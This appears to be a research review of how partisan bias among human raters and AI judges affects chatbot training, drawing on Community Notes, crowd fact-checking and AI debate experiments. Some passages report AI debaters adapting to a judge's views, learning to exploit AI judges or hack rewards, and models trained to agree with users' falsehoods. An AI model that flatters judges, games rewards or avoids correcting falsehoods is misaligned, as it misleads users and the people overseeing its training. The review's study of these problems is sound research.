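Using these tests to judge individuals would lead to many false accusations. Suppose 10% of raters have a strong partisan bias, and a short test flags 80% of them but also 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 raters, it would flag 80 who are biased and 90 who are not. An average over the whole pool is much more reliable, and a standard reward model also learns from that average.

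## Choosing and combining raters

When an audit finds that a pool of raters leans towards one party, the developer can change who is in the pool, who judges which answers, how the votes count, or what question the raters are asked. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from social media, where companies and researchers have asked ordinary people to judge news stories and posts. Rating a chatbot's answers is similar work, though raters usually do it for pay and compare two answers.

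### Small, balanced crowds

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary people with professional fact-checkers on 207 articles. Facebook supplied the articles, most of which its software had picked out as popular or probably misleading. Three fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 American crowd workers each read only the headlines and opening lines of 20 articles. The researchers then averaged the crowd workers' ratings within groups that had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

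The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When participants could see which outlet had published an article, the average rating from only eight participants correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and the average from 22 participants correlated at 0.66. Given one true article and one that was not, a group of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time.

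The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than one, so it is easier to match. If the three were about equally reliable, the group of 22 would have a correlation of about 0.57 with any one of them, a little below the 0.62 between fact-checkers. That is still impressive for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article and looked nothing up.

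Balancing the crowd between Democrats and Republicans reduced its accuracy little. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a group of 26 Democrats did not do significantly better than a balanced group of 26. Nor did groups with above-average political knowledge or scores on a reasoning test. In a large enough group, the errors of weaker raters mostly cancel out. But selecting better raters roughly halved the number needed to match the fact-checkers, so selection should matter more to a developer who can afford only three or five ratings per pair. Knowledge and reasoning helped in both parties, so a developer could select for them without losing political balance.

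These results depend on two parties of similar size. Allen and colleagues warn that in other settings, a majority might certify untruths at a minority's expense.

A mixed panel may also need a voting rule other than majority vote. Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, asked American crowd workers whether tweets from a Russian influence campaign were political, not whether they were true. Majority votes among small panels were no better than individual judgments. When a single vote was enough to label a tweet political, the odds of a correct label were more than twice as high for politically mixed panels as for uniform ones.

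The evidence for this rule is shaky, however. Panels missed about 60% of the political tweets, while individuals missed about a third, even though a rule that needs only one vote should catch more. The paper's figures for excluded participants also don't match its final sample of 468. Still, a developer could adapt the idea by letting any one rater flag an answer as false and having someone check each flagged pair. This could let a few raters who know the truth prevail over an uninformed majority.

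Raters who work together should probably not know one another's political affiliations. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation is Limited*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) had people write corrections in teams. Politically diverse teams wrote better corrections for Republican posts, but diversity made no meaningful difference for Democratic posts. The benefits of collaboration shrank when team members knew one another's affiliations.

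### When raters choose what to rate

Twitter, now X, began a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021 and later renamed it Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and rate one another's notes as helpful or unhelpful. The volunteers choose what to judge, unlike the crowd workers in Allen and colleagues' experiment.

Martel (2024) cites research on Birdwatch by Allen, Martel and Rand (2022), among other work, as evidence that participants are more likely to flag posts from the other party and to think highly of fact-checks from their own party. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, add that contributors tend to leave alone posts from their own side.

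Partisans may still be useful. A later version of Martel's paper, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, reports that more politically motivated users flag more posts and are at least as good at identifying misleading ones, although they are more biased. People most often flag posts that are both false and from political opponents. If both parties take part, each can catch errors that the other ignores. This cannot happen when a chatbot's users rate only their own conversations.

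Organised campaigns can also manipulate voluntary ratings. The Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note correcting a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note lost its "helpful" status about a day later. Allen and colleagues point out that such attacks are much harder when the company decides who rates what. A developer can get the same protection by assigning pairs of answers to raters at random.

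### How Community Notes accounts for viewpoint

Community Notes tries to publish only notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. It infers who usually disagrees from past ratings, so it does not need to ask anyone about politics. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and the algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

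$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The constant μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i_u* is how much more generous the rater is than others. The viewpoint factors *f_u* and *f_n* place the rater and the note on a single scale. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite ones. The note's term, *i_n*, is the approval that the other terms cannot explain.

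The algorithm finds the values that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on μ, *i_u* and *i_n* as on the viewpoint factors, so the algorithm attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible. A note appears publicly if its *i_n* is at least 0.40 and counts as unhelpful if its *i_n* is −0.08 or below. Notes between those thresholds need more ratings.

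Suppose a post claims that Clinton went to jail. Note A says that Republicans are lying again, while note B says that nobody charged her and links to a news report. Four raters judge both notes. The algorithm has already placed three on the left (+1) and one on the right (−1). The constant is 0.3, and all four raters are equally generous (*i_u* = 0).

| Rater | Viewpoint | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
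| First | +1 | Helpful | Helpful |
| Second | +1 | Helpful | Helpful |
| Third | +1 | Helpful | Unhelpful |
| Fourth | −1 | Unhelpful | Helpful |

Each note has the approval of three raters out of four. Without the penalties, the best fit for note A satisfies

$$0.3 + i_A + f_A = 1 \qquad\quad 0.3 + i_A - f_A = 0$$

because everyone on the left approved of it and the rater on the right did not. This gives *i_A* = 0.20 and *f_A* = 0.50. For note B, average approval was 0.67 on the left and 1 on the right, which gives *i_B* = 0.53 and *f_B* = −0.17. If the penalties apply once for each rating, the notes' own terms shrink to about 0.17 and 0.44. Only note B appears under the post.

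The real algorithm estimates all the terms together and requires at least five ratings per note and ten per rater. After a first round, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people who wrote too many unhelpful notes, then repeats the calculation. These filters removed about half the raters in the original data. They are meant to exclude careless or hostile people, but they could also exclude someone who was right when most others were wrong.

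### Accuracy, coverage and delay

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method in surveys of its users. People who saw notes chosen by algorithms of this kind were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by a simple rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", reduced agreement by 22%. More people also found the new method's notes helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

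The surveys measured whether notes changed people's minds and pleased them, and a persuasive false note could do both. Better evidence of accuracy comes from a study of notes on vaccine misinformation, which found that 97% were accurate. *The trust-consensus paradox* (De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) cites this figure, but its own analysis of a year of data found large gaps in coverage. Of 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% had a public note, and those notes took a median of 46 hours to appear. The median delay across the whole programme was 15.6 hours.

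Delay matters much less for training a chatbot, since a developer can wait for ratings before using them. Missing verdicts are a greater problem if they are mostly on partisan questions.

### Truths that one side rejects

Requiring agreement across parties may bury truths that one side rejects. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes an example from the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026. After the primary, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late batch. In fact, the Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before Pratt's, and he had gained more votes than either of his main rivals.

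DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Of the notes, 51 corrected the claim and eight argued that it was true. None of the 60 appeared publicly, even though the posts had about 25 million views and most of the notes had plenty of ratings.

De la Fuente and colleagues found something similar to this case when they reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes. They considered 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but only two had appeared. Notes with that many votes are probably among the most contested, so the failure rate for ordinary notes should be lower.

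Requiring cross-party agreement still allows some unwelcome corrections. Thomas Renault and colleagues found that the system flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* reports that Republicans wrote 81% of the flagged posts on health. Such a large imbalance would be surprising if the algorithm let either party block every correction it disliked.

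The opposite danger is that the algorithm approves a note repeating a myth that both sides believe. Nothing in the formula would stop this, because it treats approval from both sides as a sign of quality. The 97% accuracy for vaccine notes suggests that false notes seldom get through on that subject, but the two parties rarely share the same myths about vaccines. None of these studies tested the algorithm on myths that both sides believe.

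### Training a chatbot on cross-party approval

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose training language models on this kind of feedback. Several of them work on Community Notes at X. They want AI systems to write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would judge a note and combine the predictions into an estimate of the note's own term, which would serve as the reward. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on scientific citations, which is a different method.)

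The proposal concerns notes, but similar arithmetic applies to a chatbot's answers. Suppose, as before, that the constant is 0.3 and the two sides have factors of +1 and −1. Without penalties, an answer's own term is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.3. The approval rates in the table are invented.

| Answer | Approval by Clinton's supporters | Approval by her critics | Own term |
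|---|---|---|---|
| She never went to jail | 95% | 30% | 0.33 |
| She went to jail | 5% | 60% | 0.03 |
| The matter is controversial | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |

The correct answer would not be published as a note, because its score would fall below the 0.40 threshold. If the scores were used as rewards, it would still beat the false answer by 0.30 points, and training depends on the difference between scores. The objection that true answers get buried is therefore weaker for training than for publishing notes.

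The method can also partly substitute for recruiting a balanced pool. If critics made up 80% of the raters, the false answer would get more approval overall (49% against 43%), but the answers' own terms would stay the same. With an evenly split pool, the method gives the same ranking as a simple average. It is most useful when a company cannot control who rates, as with user feedback, provided enough people from the smaller side take part.

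The evasive answer scores highest. Li and colleagues warn that models may settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes that try something new, but a new kind of note can still be evasive. They also worry that models will learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, since raters judge helpfulness and may miss errors. To deal with either problem, a developer would need a separate reward for accuracy.

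### Looking things up and asking experts

Paul Resnick and colleagues tested whether looking up evidence improves people's judgments. Liberal and conservative crowd workers judged 374 articles. One group only read the article, a second also had to search for evidence and provide the best link they found, and a third reviewed links that the searchers had collected. Searching and reviewing links both reduced disagreement between liberals and conservatives. Searching brought the workers closest to journalists' judgments, and panels of 16 or more searchers matched another journalist's ratings better than a panel of three journalists did.

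Wojcik and colleagues cite a similar result, but also a study in which well-informed crowd workers did worse than professional fact-checkers even with help from algorithms. Aslett and colleagues found that searching can also make false news seem more believable. The way people search may explain part of the difference. Wojcik and colleagues mention research suggesting that fact-checkers outperform students and historians because they leave a page quickly and see what other sources say about it. A developer could teach raters this habit, and could also save money by having a few people from each party collect links for everyone else to review.

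Professional fact-checkers are an imperfect standard too. In Allen and colleagues' study, all three fact-checkers chose the same category (such as true or misleading) for only 49% of articles, and each chose a different one for 9%. Their ratings were less correlated for political articles (0.56) than for the rest (0.69), so developers should not rely on a single expert for political questions.

Experts may also face distrust. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans considered fact-checkers biased. Some participants in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) assumed that expert panels would lean liberal. This distrust matters less for a chatbot than for a public label because the chatbot's users never see who rated its answers, but it could matter a great deal if a company has to defend its choices. Experts seem most valuable for writing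 answer keys, deciding pairs on which a balanced group is split, and judging technical questions that ordinary raters cannot answer.

### Separating the writer from the judge

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic under author-coupled rating, where the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. A company that pays people to write prompts could cheaply guard against this by sending each prompt to someone else for judging. It could also hide any opinion the writer expressed and show the judge only the question and the two answers, so that the judge can't reward an answer for agreeing with the writer.

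The person who wrote the prompt knows best whether a cover letter sounds right or an explanation was clear, so it makes sense to let prompt writers judge those qualities and have other people judge the facts. This separation is harder with ordinary users, because a company would have to show their conversations to strangers.

### Separate questions about accuracy and preference

If raters only choose the better answer, a developer cannot tell whether they believed a falsehood or disliked the correction. Asking raters which answer is more accurate and then which they prefer would separate the two. Some datasets already do something similar. HelpSteer2, for example, scores correctness separately from helpfulness.

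The wording of the question matters. Wojcik and colleagues asked people whether a misleading tweet was accurate and whether they agreed with its main claim. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.45 among people who saw no corrective note, and 0.29 among those who saw one. Notes made people less likely to agree with the claim but had no significant effect on their accuracy ratings. The researchers suspect that some people accepted the correction but still felt the tweet spoke to "a larger truth". Raters should therefore be asked about the specific claim, such as whether Clinton went to jail, rather than about the answer as a whole.

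A developer could then train one reward model on preferences and another on accuracy judgments, and use

$$r = r_{\text{preference}} + k\, r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

where *k* sets the importance of accuracy. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the false answer, but 55% say that the true one is more accurate. The false answer leads by 0.41 points on preference, and the true one leads by 0.20 points on accuracy. The true answer wins overall only if *k* is greater than about 2. If most raters sincerely believe the falsehood, increasing *k* makes matters worse.

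Asking raters about accuracy first may also make their preferences less partisan, as it did for sharing decisions in the experiment by Gawronski and colleagues.

### What companies disclose

X has published the Community Notes algorithm along with the notes and ratings, which allowed DiResta and de la Fuente and colleagues to find its failures. In a public comment posted by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, outside analysts say their research was possible only because of this openness.

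AI developers have disclosed much less. OpenAI, for example, did not report the politics of InstructGPT's raters or of the users whose clicks helped train GPT-4o. Lambert observes that the leading laboratories treat preference data as a competitive asset, which helps explain why they disclose so little.

Companies could allow some outside scrutiny without publishing individual ratings. They could report how many people rated political answers, which countries those raters lived in, how the company assigned the work, and whether prompt writers judged their own conversations. The most useful figure would be how often each party's supporters chose the true answer on mirrored test questions. Publishing this as an average would not reveal any rater's politics.

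### What balance would cost

Allen and colleagues paid their raters 15 cents a minute, so ten ratings of one article cost about 90 cents. The earlier guess was that about 2,500 in a million comparisons concern a fact on which the parties disagree. Ten balanced ratings of each would cost about $2,250, or $22,500 if judging two full answers takes ten times as long as judging a headline. If the developer could not pick out those comparisons and had to include all 25,000 political requests for information, the ratings would cost about $225,000 at the slower pace, less than half of Lambert's estimate for even a smaller data contract.

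Waiting for agreement across parties would be more expensive. The R Street Institute (2026), an American think tank, calculated that Community Notes uses 304 ratings for each successful correction written by AI and 908 for each one written by a person. Volunteers supply these ratings free, but at the rate Allen and colleagues paid, they would cost about $27 per AI correction and $81 per human one. A developer who only needs to know which of two answers deserves the higher reward can stop collecting ratings much sooner, and could spend some of the savings on raters who look up the facts.

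## Helping biased raters judge, and replacing them with AI judges

Even a well-chosen rater may be unable to answer a question, and few raters have time to research one. A developer can have AI systems do the research and present arguments to the rater. In debate, a training method Irving and Askell discussed in 2019, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. On the Clinton question, one system would have to argue that she went to jail, and its opponent could ask for the court, the date and the sentence.

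Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Consultancy resembles a user giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one answer. Hired raters who compare two answers already see both sides, although neither answer responds to the other. Debate's advantage over consultancy is therefore probably larger than its advantage over ordinary comparisons would be.

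### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked every claim in the source dataset against journal articles. Participants answered once, went through three rounds of argument with GPT-4o, in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. The analysis covered 448 sessions with each method, and the consultant argued for the right answer in about half of its sessions.

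| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Debate, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream views | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical views | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptics were 5 points more accurate, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.2). The gap was smaller for sceptics because consultancy happened to make them more accurate and mainstream judges less accurate, not because debate helped them less. The difference between the two groups' gaps was not significant either (p = 0.13).

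The group averages are a weak test of partisan bias. The true claim about cloth masks would suit someone who doubts that masks work. If other true claims suited believers, each group's bias could have cancelled out in its average.

### Resistance or deference

If people protect their opinions, we would expect them to resist a consultant who argues against those opinions. Rahman and colleagues also sorted the consultancy sessions by whether the consultant argued for the judge's first answer.

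| The consultant | Sessions | Judges who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the judge and was right | 135 | 10% |
| Agreed with the judge and was wrong | 90 | 19% |
| Disagreed with the judge and was right | 83 | 75% |
| Disagreed with the judge and was wrong | 140 | 51% |

Judges who met an opposing consultant changed their answer 60% of the time, and half of those who had been right gave up the right answer. These figures suggest deference more than the resistance that Rahman and colleagues say disagreement often triggered. Most first answers were right, so opposing consultants were usually wrong. They led 62 judges from a wrong answer to a right one and 71 from a right answer to a wrong one.

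Mainstream judges were more easily misled than sceptics. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer persuaded 61% of the mainstream judges who had been right, compared with 39% of the sceptics who had been right, although each group had only 34 people. Debate gave mainstream judges some protection, as they went from right to wrong in 23% of all consultancy sessions but only 9% of all debates.

However, someone who has just guessed that a claim about aerosols is true has little to defend, because the guess isn't part of their political identity. They may change their mind more easily than one of Clinton's critics would.

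### Debates about unfamiliar science

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected one judgment from each of 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments, which covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image versions of biological molecules.

The researchers measured beliefs in two steps. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built supersonic aircraft. This showed whether their general belief was correct, and the researchers kept the correct and incorrect groups roughly equal in size. Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the United States had either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research and concluded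 that such flights were not viable. After the debate or consultancy, participants in the main comparison answered the specific question again.

Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Debate corrected 35% of the people who had been wrong and misled 11% of those who had been right. Consultants corrected 41% and misled 44%, so they were about as likely to mislead someone who had been right as to correct someone who had been wrong.

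The comparison between the two methods is less certain than the gain from debate. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, and the final 9-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points.

Combining judgments helped further. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. Majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, weighting produced only two more correct groups out of 72 than majority voting. Live discussion after the debate did not make people more accurate.

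Confidence may be a worse guide on partisan questions, since the more confident participants in Gawronski and colleagues' research were also more partisan. Carro and colleagues chose nonpartisan topics for their experiment, partly because politically polarized ones often lack an objective answer and they wanted to study people with weak prior beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft is unlikely to lose friends by admitting the mistake. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help with ignorance and honest error, which probably cause many of raters' mistakes, but it provides little evidence about raters who want a falsehood to be true.

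### Debaters who want to win

Neither experiment trained the debaters to win. Irving and Askell worried that training would teach AI systems to exploit a biased judge, and there are signs that language models already adapt to their audience. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models read a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with the answer they normally gave to a moral or otherwise subjective question, then chose which side to argue. They tended to choose the judge's side, even though they were more persuasive when they argued for their usual answer.

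A developer could hide the judge's politics from the debaters, but debaters trained on thousands of verdicts could still learn what persuades the pool of judges as a whole. The 2026 paper cites one experiment in which training through debate reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) and another in which debaters learned to exploit an AI judge. Nobody seems to have trained debaters on verdicts from a pool of human partisans, which would be the most informative test for political questions.

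### What AI judges know

A developer could also replace the human judge with a language model that compares the answers. The best argument for this is that language models have more knowledge than human judges. On the questions about science and technology, five commercial models chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate, while people chose it about half the time.

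Debate did not reliably help these judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Debate can add little when a judge would answer correctly without it, and a wrong argument may mislead a weak judge.

AI judges also have no party loyalties. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the materials from four experiments on political motivated reasoning, including information about which party supported a policy. The models' opinions did not shift between conditions as people's had. This is mildly reassuring, but many of the models were small or old, and several declined to answer too often for a fair comparison. The models also rated the strength of arguments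 differently from people, which could matter if they judge political answers.

Assigning human characteristics to an AI judge has had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographics and COVID-19 beliefs of their participants. Its accuracy after debate was 78.5% when the debaters knew these details, compared with 69.8% without any persona. In 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, and its accuracy fell from 13% before debate to 8% after.

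### Bias in AI judges

An AI model can have a political lean even though it belongs to no party, because it learned from human text and usually from human ratings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models keep some of the leanings of the language model they start from, even when developers train them on identical preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", while one built on Google's Gemma favored "Love". A developer who changes the raters but keeps the same starting model may therefore keep some of that model's bias.

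Recent measurements of AI judges suggest moderate political bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges chosen to span the political range of the models it had tested: Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.7-Sonnet. On a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning, they gave a clearly left-wing answer an average of 50, a clearly right-wing one −62 and a balanced one 15.5. Their scores clearly separated the two sides, but all three judges placed the balanced answer somewhat to the left. Either the judges shared a bias, which would also explain their close agreement, or the answer was not quite balanced.

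Other judges differed mainly in strictness. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), all four AI judges found more political bias in Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, than in Wikipedia, but they varied widely in how often they called an article neutral. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had four models classify the opinions a chatbot expressed in 300 conversations. All four agreed on 70% of them. Grok 4.2 differed most, probably because it more often labeled opinions neutral when the others labeled them as leaning one way. Strictness, like a human rater's general distrust, matters little when a judge compares two answers.

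A more direct test is to hide the political cue. *Poli-Bias* (2026) measures how models treat different countries in international conflicts. It removed the countries' names before its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the answers. The scores changed only slightly, and a second judge from another company ranked the models similarly. A developer could remove party names in the same way, but that wouldn't hide the party in a question about Clinton.

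Giving the judge a political questionnaire would be less useful. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), a model's measured lean may partly reflect agreement with the kind of person it infers is asking the questions.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

AI judges also seem to favor answers that agree with their own. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference, which should require no knowledge of the subject. When the researchers replaced the reference with a wrong answer, the models often rejected candidates that matched it. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

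The problem almost disappeared when the replacement answer was the judge's own mistaken one, so the models evidently could follow the instructions. They had trouble when the reference contradicted what they had learned. Asking them to reason step by step or giving them more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

This resistance to the reference helps when the model is right and the reference is wrong, but it does harm when the reference corrects the model, for example with the result of an election held after its training. GPT-5's scores suggest that better models can largely avoid this harm, but *Task Matters* (2025) argues from GPT-5.2's behaviour on related tasks that the problem could get worse in stronger models.

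An AI judge's mistakes may also be more concentrated than those of human raters. In the earlier estimate, a politically balanced pool of raters chose the falsehood 22% of the time, or in about 110 of 500 relevant comparisons. An AI judge that was wrong about 5% of the claims would make about 25 wrong choices, but it might repeat the same mistake every time one of those claims came up. If it picked a particular falsehood 95% of the time, the best-fitting reward would put the falsehood 2.9 points ahead of the truth, whereas with the human pool the truth leads by 1.3 points. This AI judge would make a model more truthful overall than the human pool would, but it could teach the model a few falsehoods very firmly.

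### Panels of AI judges

Using several copies of the same model would not fix such errors. Carro and colleagues formed panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, told some to hold the right general belief and others the wrong one, and let them discuss each debate. Copies in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer. In panels of three, outnumbered copies with the right belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while outnumbered copies with the wrong belief switched to it only 18% of the time.

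Copies of one model are likely to find the same bad arguments convincing, which could explain why the wrong side did better. Carro and colleagues also suggest that judges told to hold the false belief may have stuck to it more firmly. The pattern reversed when the panels combined different models with different personas. In mixed panels of seven, outnumbered judges abandoned the right answer 11% of the time and adopted it 28% of the time. The experiment does not separate the effect of the models from that of the personas, and it does not show that a uniform panel of people would behave like copies of Claude.

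Forcing a panel to agree was particularly harmful. Three copies of Claude were right 44% of the time when they had to reach a consensus and 54% of the time when they voted.

How a developer presents the answers also affects an AI judge's verdict. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when it came as a user's reply than when they saw both arguments side by side. The judge should therefore see both answers at once, preferably without the user's opinion.

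### Who writes the principles

AI judges need instructions. Written principles have an advantage over raters' private preferences because outsiders can read and criticize them, but the principles still contain choices about politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One is discussing politics in a way that nobody could identify as liberal or conservative. Another includes the statement "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives", although it also calls for presenting objective data.

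A judge applying that last trait to the Clinton question might prefer an answer that states the facts without lecturing the user, or one that avoids the correction altogether. Anthropic separately says that Claude should be accurate on any topic, so it presumably intends the first reading. But the reward depends on how the judge reads a principle, even if its author meant something else.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, show how scoring answers on well-meant values can reward agreement with falsehoods. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude instructed the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

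The researchers then trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that followed these instructions. For each of 20 values, they also trained a version with a judge instructed to favour the opposite. Models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite versions and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The difference was small but in the same direction for all 20 values, which the researchers had picked as likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions.

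Human ratings are not clearly worse than those of AI judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI judge to examine three sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, raters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured agreement by 23 points. Raters in the Community Alignment dataset slightly favoured disagreement. So whether an AI judge would be an improvement depends on which raters it replaces as well as on its instructions.

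Companies also write their principles under political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was promoting its efforts to be neutral while the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". A government or a company's owners could change a written principle much faster than they could change the views of thousands of raters, and the new principle would apply to every comparison at once.

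AI judges apply instructions more consistently than people. In Anthropic's tests of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual cases, while human graders agreed on 85% in a similar exercise. But AI judges could still interpret a principle differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. The tests also measured equal treatment of two sides, not accuracy, so a model that invented equally good evidence for both might do well.

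### Where automatic checks stop

Automatic checks avoid some of these problems when a question has a short, fixed answer. A program can compare a date or a vote count with an official record, so raters' politics don't affect the result. It is harder to check whether a tax cut raised revenue, because the answer depends on what would have happened without the cut. A chatbot may also mislead with true statements, for example by describing every investigation of Clinton and mentioning only at the end that nobody charged her.

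For longer answers, developers usually need a language model to decide whether the text matches a reference, which brings back the problem Lee and colleagues found. Checking citations has a similar limit. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) uses AI judges, calibrated through human review, to test whether the sources in AI-written research reports support the claims attached to them. Such a check can catch an invented quotation, but an answer that accurately cites a false story on a partisan website could still pass.

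A developer can narrow the judges' task by checking the central fact separately from the rest of the answer. On the Clinton question, an automatic check could use court records to verify what the answer says about whether she went to jail, and human or AI judges could assess the tone and explanation.
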